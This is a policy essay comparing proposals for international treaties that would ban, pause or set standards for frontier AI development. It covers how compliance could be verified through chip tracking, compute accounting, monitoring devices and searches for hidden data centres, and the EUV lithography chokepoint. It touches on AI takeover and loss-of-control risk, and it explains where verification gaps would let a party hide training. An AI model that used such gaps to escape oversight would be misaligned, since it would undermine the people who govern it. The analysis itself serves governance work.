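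The permission to run existing models depends on a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025, that those models could do little to help anyone create superintelligence. A year later Barnett still described existing systems as not "catastrophically dangerous", a term he defines broadly to include models that could greatly speed up the development of something worse. The "Critical" rating that two OpenAI models have since received is for hacking, not AI research. However, the draft would exempt whatever models exist on the day it takes effect, so each month of delay would exempt more capable models.

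Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. Barnett regards controlling use as much harder, because a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. Inspectors would have to find and watch even small groups of chips, and a developer who deleted a model could not prove that no copies remained. These difficulties are MIRI's main practical argument for setting limits before anyone is sure they are needed.

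### A pause ordered by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues would also set a compute threshold, but a developer who crossed it would face audits instead of a ban. They give no number and leave safety institutes to set and revise the threshold. The earlier proposals they review start regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model at agreed stages of its development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

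The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, whereas several other proposals would let such a laboratory build models that no one else may build. For example, a draft by the campaigner Tolga Bilge would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and cap that laboratory's runs at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under this design, far more depends on the quality of the tests. Researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests trials in which non-experts attempt such a task with and without a model's help, because governments would find the results hard to dismiss. Britain's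 institute has said that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

The institutes would also need to agree on what is unacceptable. Whether the Zero Energy result justifies a pause, for example, depends on how well the models' safeguards work, who can get access to the models and how much defenders gain from them. Scholefield and colleagues leave this judgment to the institutes and do not settle what happens if the institutes disagree. Some institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so others would have to accept their results. An American institute might then decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to trust that decision without being able to check it.

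How strict the treaty is also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, development can continue after an inconclusive test. Miotti and Wasil argue that the developer should instead have to show that the model is safe, in which case an inconclusive test would stop development. Scholefield and colleagues partly adopt this stricter approach by letting institutes demand a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is below a set figure. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate such risks because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. If the institutes fully enforced the stricter rule, the conditional pause could become close to a ban.

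### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear bargain, would target countries rather than individual training runs. It would restrict only large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and a country that failed certification could reform its rules and apply again.

A certified country could allow training runs of any size. It would have to require developers to report frontier runs in advance, protect their model weights from theft and let outsiders test their models. Later it might also require them to get approval before a run or a release. When Belfield wrote in 2024, governments were settling on 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for such duties, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. He expects the threshold to rise as frontier runs grow, so that the rules continue to affect only a few companies, whereas MIRI expects its ceiling to fall as algorithms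 improve.

Members would build the arrangement in four steps. They would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for passing chips on properly, build security features into new chips, and finally cut off countries that had not joined. The controls would affect less than 1% of high-end chips.

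Belfield argues that withholding chips works because they become outdated too quickly for a country to stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. Scher and colleagues object to plans that track only new chips, since existing ones may already be enough to train a dangerous model. Both can be right. A country without new chips falls behind its rivals, but the compute needed for a model that can help make a biological weapon does not increase as the frontier advances. The Secure Chips Agreement would therefore be better at rewarding responsible governments than at stopping a government determined to train such a model.

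Belfield also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need fewer chips. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a club of chip-makers that judged their laws, much as many countries resent the nuclear powers' privileges. China would probably start outside the agreement. Belfield replies that American export controls already shut China out, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

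### Ban, pause or safety standards

Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills against superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban it in the United States and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). These are national measures, but a government that passed one would have a strong interest in getting others to do the same.

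The best argument for a ban is that there may be no second chance. Scher and colleagues argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could learn from the failure of a system able to take over, and methods that work on weaker models might not work on that one. They add that other industries would never accept a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure some experts give. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

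Someone can accept all this and still doubt the case for a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind MIRI's draft, makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best response or for adopting one now. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap with the argument about dangerous models that already exist. They do less to show that a treaty would last as long as they want it to, which could be decades.

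The main drawback of a long halt is that people would go without the benefits of more advanced AI. Finke assumes that governments negotiating such a treaty would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for years. Existing models and specialised tools would preserve some of those gains, but probably not the largest, which are expected from more general systems. A temporary ban postpones these benefits and a permanent one gives them up, so how the ban ends matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Finke found no such condition in the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed, and expects governments to disagree about when experts had met it. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out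 when development can safely resume. However, developers who expect the ban to lapse will spend that period preparing for its end.

A halt may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause. Because compute keeps growing, a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts just under 19 months, or 25.5 months if both sides also do matched safety research that each can verify. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why MIRI wants to limit chip production and research as well as training.

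The case for a conditional pause is that it would halt a model only after governments' own experts had found it dangerous. Governments that would never agree to halt a profitable industry because of a theory might agree to that. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar proposal that OpenAI's leaders made on 30 November. They want companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But the institutes will order a pause too late if a model's worst abilities appear suddenly or testers fail to find them.

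Safety standards without a halt can begin with laws and export controls that governments already have. They let useful work continue, and they apply to a handful of very large companies that can afford to comply. Belfield notes that the nuclear regime also took decades to build, and that governments can tighten rules as they learn more. Standards are the easiest of the three approaches to start, and they suit dangers that people already understand, such as stolen model weights or help with hacking. They are much weaker against loss of control, because nobody has yet invented a method of preventing it that regulators could require.

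All three approaches could concentrate power. If development continues under safety standards, the first company or government to build superintelligence could gain enormous power over everyone else. Belfield warns that a government with a national AI project could use it to undermine democracy. A ban would prevent that, but it would also protect whoever was ahead when it began, because the companies with the best models could go on using them and nobody else could legally train a rival.

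The current MIRI draft would give the American and Chinese governments considerable power. Either could refuse any medium-sized training run in a member country, including one planned by a commercial competitor. The two would also form the council that makes decisions under the treaty, and other countries would have to keep the same limits without a vote unless those two admitted them to it. Under the earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected, would have decided most questions by majority vote. A medium-sized run could have gone ahead if the international agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

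## How compliance could be checked

*Verification* is how each party to a treaty checks whether the others are keeping to its limits. For AI, inspectors would have to locate the chips, find out what their owners use them for, and look for undeclared sites.

Two reports cover most of this subject, and both assume that the violator could be a rich and determined state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how feasible each method is and how much research it still needs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how the methods could back one another up.

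Baker and colleagues started from a framework the IAEA uses for nuclear material and collected more than 20 verification methods, mostly from earlier research. They rated each method for effectiveness, false alarms, secrecy, security, speed and cost, then looked for ways to defeat it and tried to fix the weaknesses. They also asked 18 experts, in fields from computer security to international relations, to point out mistakes. This kind of study can find flaws in a method, but confirming that the method works requires building it and attacking it. The report also covers only large operations, with thousands of advanced chips running for months, while MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of groups of chips hundreds of times smaller.

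The report groups its main methods by similarity into six *layers*, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Group | Layer | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in chips | Security features | Chips keep signed records of their own work | A state could probably defeat current designs |
| Attached monitoring devices | Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
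| Attached monitoring devices | Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs | Readings are imprecise, and some of the analysis is unsolved |
| Methods that rely on people | Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to inspectors | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Methods that rely on people | Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie well |
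| Methods that rely on people | National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think governments would need little preparation to start using the methods that rely on people, though nobody knows how reliable those methods would be. They expect that cheats could get around both the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

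### Finding the chips

The simplest method is to count chips. The owner of a data centre declares how many it holds, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras that would show anyone taking them away. This gives a dependable figure for one building. The host has to let foreign inspectors in, but the inspectors do not need to see any code, data or model weights. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin this immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but points out that it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits.

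Inspectors cannot tell from a count what the chips are doing or whether the owner left any off the declaration. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it is made and later check that it is where it should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors recorded every new chip, they would have to search only for those made before the treaty began.

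Inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in real networks are slower, so the chip is probably much closer.

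The host discloses little, because this "ping" reveals the chip's rough location but none of its data. But the method works only if the chip can keep its identifying key secret. It also leaves most of what a treaty would need to verify unchecked. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who has access to it and what they do with it, and a ping checks only location.

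Location checks are further along than other kinds of verification because the United States wants them for its export controls. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, presented optional location software for data centres in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 the company made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and relies partly on signal timing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

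The US Congress is considering a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would accept inspections, companies' own statements or pings as proof of a chip's location. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could meet those demands. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it requires its own customers to use location software, so it is unlikely to think the idea impossible.

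It is less clear whether the checks are worth their cost. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares several methods and favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. It concludes that this system would give investigators useful leads at a bearable cost, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. The same month, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Location software might show that a chip had disappeared from a customer's data centre, but investigators would still have to find out where it went.

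### Establishing what the chips are used for

A chip that is where it is supposed to be may be answering students' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could use *compute accounting* to check. They would work out how much computing a data centre's chips could have done, subtract the work they can confirm, and see whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. If inspectors can confirm 95% of the hours, the other 360,000 could have supplied about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a training run, so two months of unconfirmed hours would be enough for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, reaching it at the same rate would take about 16 years. A treaty with a low limit therefore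 needs much more precise accounting than one with a high limit.

To confirm a declared training run, inspectors would need the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. They would repeat random stretches of the run on computers they trusted and check whether the results nearly matched. A match is good evidence that the run took place as declared. However, the host would have to put its most valuable secrets on a computer that somebody else has secured. The method also misses any work that the host did not declare, and researchers do not yet have complete tests for forged records.

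Inspectors would use monitoring devices to look for undeclared work. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. The host has to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the encryption keys. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but manufacturers keep the design of the connecting hardware secret and sometimes build it into the same package as the chip. Taps further out are easier to install but capture less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would keep a record of traffic that both sides could rely on later, but the design is only schematic so far.

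An analogue sensor measures a physical quantity, usually the power a chip draws. If the chips use more power or time than the declared job needs, they may also be doing something else. Sensors expose less of the host's data than taps do, but inspectors have to infer the work from its side effects, and small violations fall within the margin of error. Research on this is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the electric current supplied to a chip, and cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training episodes hidden in work declared as serving users.

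Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do, which would leave less to monitor. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. That is enough to send text to users, but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a training run spread over many such groups. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. The main doubt concerns *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It requires less communication, so the limits might not slow it much, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

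In principle, the chips themselves could provide the fullest record. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. But the host has physical control of the chip, and inspectors may not trust the company that made it. Such features also have a mixed history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Intel reports that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in similar security technologies made by Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

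Restrictions on research would need even more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all user prompts and model responses for signs of banned work. AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding one more would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be much harder.

Some of this equipment now exists in prototype. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of H200s and repeats the rack's work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so governments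 should learn more from these tests than from a developer's demonstration. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that would attach to existing AI chips and monitor them. But they say the vast majority of the methods they review still need years of research. Until then, they argue, governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

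### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these checks works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding such sites to be the first part of verification to fail as limits become stricter. Barten also helped write the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. Analysts look for features such as unusually large cooling plants. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records can help if power companies share them, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

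Inspectors can also start from chip sales. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% to specific buildings, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips and leave about a million unexplained, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

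That is a high limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their figure of 10,000 for what satellites can reliably find comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

How much these sizes matter depends on a treaty's compute limit. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and satellites might well miss a site that small. The same chips would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A search that found nothing would therefore be good evidence against secret training at today's frontier, but poor evidence of compliance with MIRI's limit.

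For smaller sites, inspectors would rely heavily on what employees tell them. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and probably leave out many who built or maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme could let employees see, in confidence, what their employer had declared and report whether it was true. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and the programme could offer anonymity or a reward. Employees who don't want to report anything may still reveal a violation in interviews if their accounts conflict. Interviews require the host to let its staff talk to foreigners, but it can insist on a narrow list of questions.

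National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the consent of the country they are monitoring, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Smaller countries would mostly have to rely on what the larger ones chose to tell them. Baker and colleagues think that relying on intelligence agencies could work in an agreement between the United States and China, since each would have good reason to expose the other's violations.

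All the methods that rely on people become weaker if a government confines a secret project to a few trusted staff, and automation may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can maintain any fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.

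### What several layers add up to

Every method misses some violations, so inspectors would use several at once. If three methods each missed half of all violations, and did so independently, a violation would have a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of escaping all three.

Verification layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. In practice, layers often share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors are both useless at a site nobody has found, and a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

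A shared weakness can greatly increase the number of violations that go undetected. Suppose that 18 of 72 violations exploit a weakness common to all three layers, so every layer misses them. Each layer also misses 18 of the other 54, so it still misses half overall. If the layers are independent for those 54, all three will miss only one in 27 of them, which is two. In total, 20 violations go undetected, compared with nine if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer with the same weakness could catch at most two more, so inspectors would do better to look for a method that fails in different circumstances.

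Layers of verification can also strengthen one another. Anyone who wants to tamper with a monitoring device needs engineers to do it, and one of them may disclose it. This is the best reason to combine technical methods with human ones, even where the human ones are unreliable alone.

A party that wants to cheat will look for the part of the verification system with the worst coverage, however many layers the system has. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, the party would build a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught. Better accounting at declared data centres would not change that risk.

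More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent layers wrongly flagged one in 20 honest countries every year, at least one layer would flag about one in seven. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand wider access or a temporary shutdown.

### Checking without giving away secrets

To confirm what a data centre has been doing, an inspector needs some way to test its weights, code and data, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Methods that reveal less of this material, such as counting chips or measuring power, also give weaker evidence of what the computers were used for.

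Monitoring equipment can itself raise suspicion, because a hidden function could be used for spying or sabotage. In the summer of 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about what it called "serious security issues" with its chips. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied this. The regulator objected to location tracking as a threat, although American legislators want it as a safeguard. A treaty could hardly rely on a monitoring system run solely by one party's leading chip company.

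Inspectors would worry in turn that the host had tampered with the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple design, perhaps developing it together, and publish it. Each side could watch the devices being made and take a random sample apart. Simple sensors suit this approach better than advanced AI chips, whose designs are far more complex and commercially valuable.

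One proposal for the most sensitive data is a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side provides and secures the machines, so it can trust their results. The host controls everything that leaves the building, including people and cables. Weights, code and data go in, and little more than a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" comes out. The output is too small for anyone to smuggle out a model's weights in it.

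*Confidential computing* is meant to do something similar inside a chip. The host supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted tests, and the chip will use them only in a program that both have approved. Inspectors under a Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need a tool like this to test a foreign company's model without taking a copy. Britain's AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But all the partners in that pilot were willing, and existing chips may not be secure enough when one of the parties is a hostile state.

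A verdict without supporting detail also makes it hard to investigate further. A human auditor who finds something odd can ask follow-up questions, but will remember any secrets they learn. An AI auditor could also adapt its questions, and the host could insist on wiping its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues think this might become feasible, but do not know when such auditors will be reliable enough.

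AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this technology. Its proposal, *whole-lab inspection*, would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk round the data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs and code, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records. The article accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that states can steal them anyway, through hackers or bribed employees.

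A major advantage of the proposal is that it could start soon. Inspectors with this much access could also check detailed rules that sensors could not. The argument about theft is weaker. Stealing a company's methods takes time and may fail, whereas inspection would give a rival all of them at once, and the leading country would have the most to lose. Sharing those methods could also help the weaker side build the dangerous systems that the agreement was meant to delay. Inspectors would still depend on records produced by the host country's companies, and would need other ways to find undeclared or military projects. Whole-lab inspection would therefore suit governments that are more worried about the technology than about each other.

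Before signing an agreement, governments could run joint trials to learn how much access they can tolerate. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the experiment helped advance later arms-control agreements. A similar trial for AI could begin with a single rack of chips running harmless work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The following month, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the necessary technical skills together.

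## The essential components that smaller countries supply

Any treaty that limits compute would rely on very few companies being able to make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring the narrowest parts of the supply chain, including memory, fabrication and the lithography machines used in fabrication. Most of the companies that do this work are in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

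A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly replace. The think tank Chatham House describes specialising in these steps as one way smaller countries can gain influence over AI. Its main example is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. However, the Netherlands has had far less influence over American policy than one would expect from ASML's market share.

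### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually by Nvidia. The company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips specialised for AI, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A factory coats a *wafer*, a thin disc of very pure silicon, with *photoresist*, a chemical that reacts to light, and then prints the design on it. Japanese companies are major suppliers of both wafers and photoresist, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains.

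A *lithography* machine prints the circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto the coated wafer. The factory washes away the parts of the coating that the light has softened, etches the silicon this exposes, and repeats the process for each layer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany.

The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the world's advanced fabrication. It also does most of the *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

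| Component or step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | About a decade |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | About a decade |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), among others | 90% for the top five companies | Several years |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Most of the market | Several years |
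| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% for Taiwan, from a 2021 source | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Two to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 83% | Two years or more |

The replacement times for EUV machines and mirrors are based on expert opinion about China's attempt to build its own. Those for memory and packaging are based on when new plants will open. All three makers of HBM have sold almost everything they can produce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. SK Hynix plans to open an HBM plant in Indiana in 2028, and TSMC plans advanced packaging in the United States before 2029, according to *Fab Tracker Q226*. The figures for wafers, photoresist and fabrication are guesses based on how long it takes to build a plant and for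 customers to approve its products.

A country that loses access to a component takes much longer to replace it if no other supplier helps. In early 2023 the American think tank CSIS estimated in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that China, by itself, would probably need decades to replace the American chip-making equipment it could no longer buy. With Dutch or Japanese help, it might have needed only a year or two. So a country that withholds a component may achieve little unless other possible suppliers do the same.

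Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, while advanced packaging scores 8,100.

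In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The index for memory is therefore:

10,000 × (0.50² + 0.33² + 0.18²) ≈ 3,900

But the South Korean government could restrict exports by both of its companies. Counting them as one supplier raises the index to about 7,200. South Korea therefore has a stronger position than either company alone.

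A supplier can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu shows that a higher price adds to the cost of the final product in proportion to the component's share of that cost. If photoresist made up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip only about 1% more expensive. To have much effect, Japan would have to stop selling photoresist, which is far more hostile than raising the price. South Korea could have more effect with a price increase, because memory made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

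### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print much finer circuits. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to about 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors. The light reflects about eleven times on its way to the wafer, and each mirror returns at most 70% of it, as the newsletter writer Winston explains. At most about 2% of the light therefore reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), so the light source has to be very powerful and the mirrors almost perfect.

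Much of the early research on EUV was American. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, three US government laboratories worked on it until budget cuts threatened the programme in 1996. Intel then organised a group of companies that invested more than $270 million over six years to continue the work. The group kept out Nikon and Canon because many Americans feared Japanese competition. It admitted ASML on condition that the company open an American research centre and buy 55% of the components for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers, but nobody enforced these commitments.

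In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the only other equipment maker in the group, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It later paid $2.5 billion for Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the work by buying 23% of ASML. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014. The machines did not succeed commercially until 2018, by which time Nikon had effectively given up.

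A new competitor would need this money and time, as well as skills that engineers can learn only by working on the machines. It would also need parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and for each of the hardest parts, only one is qualified. An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese rival that the company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints.

The machines' American origins give the US government some control over them. ASML makes them under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and Cymer still builds the light source in San Diego. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the United States apply its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or software. Another rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of American parts. The US government can set that share at zero, so a single American part can be enough to bring a machine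 under US controls, even though ASML buys most of its components in Europe. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) calls this a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports.

### The Dutch export talks

No EUV machine had gone to China when the United States first intervened. After American and Dutch officials met in late 2018 and early 2019, the Dutch prime minister decided not to renew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert quoted in IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, says the two governments agreed at the time that older DUV machines did not need restrictions. A few years later, the United States asked for restrictions on DUV machines too.

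Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines the second round of talks, from 2022 to 2024, to test whether ASML gave the Netherlands influence. The talks concerned immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, which pass light through a layer of water to sharpen the pattern. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AISI, interviewed former senior officials from both governments.

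In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of chip-making equipment. It then wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling advanced lithography machines to China and to keep their companies from making the sales that American companies had lost. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose this, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the issue with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month.

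The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's best immersion machines in June 2023. In September it issued licences that let the company keep shipping until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials complained, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the most advanced models in January 2024.

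In October 2023, the United States extended its export controls to two older ASML models if Chinese buyers would use them to make advanced chips, however little American content the machines had. The Netherlands regained control over licensing those models by adopting matching rules in September 2024. In December 2024, the United States used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to control shipments of ASML machines from third countries as well.

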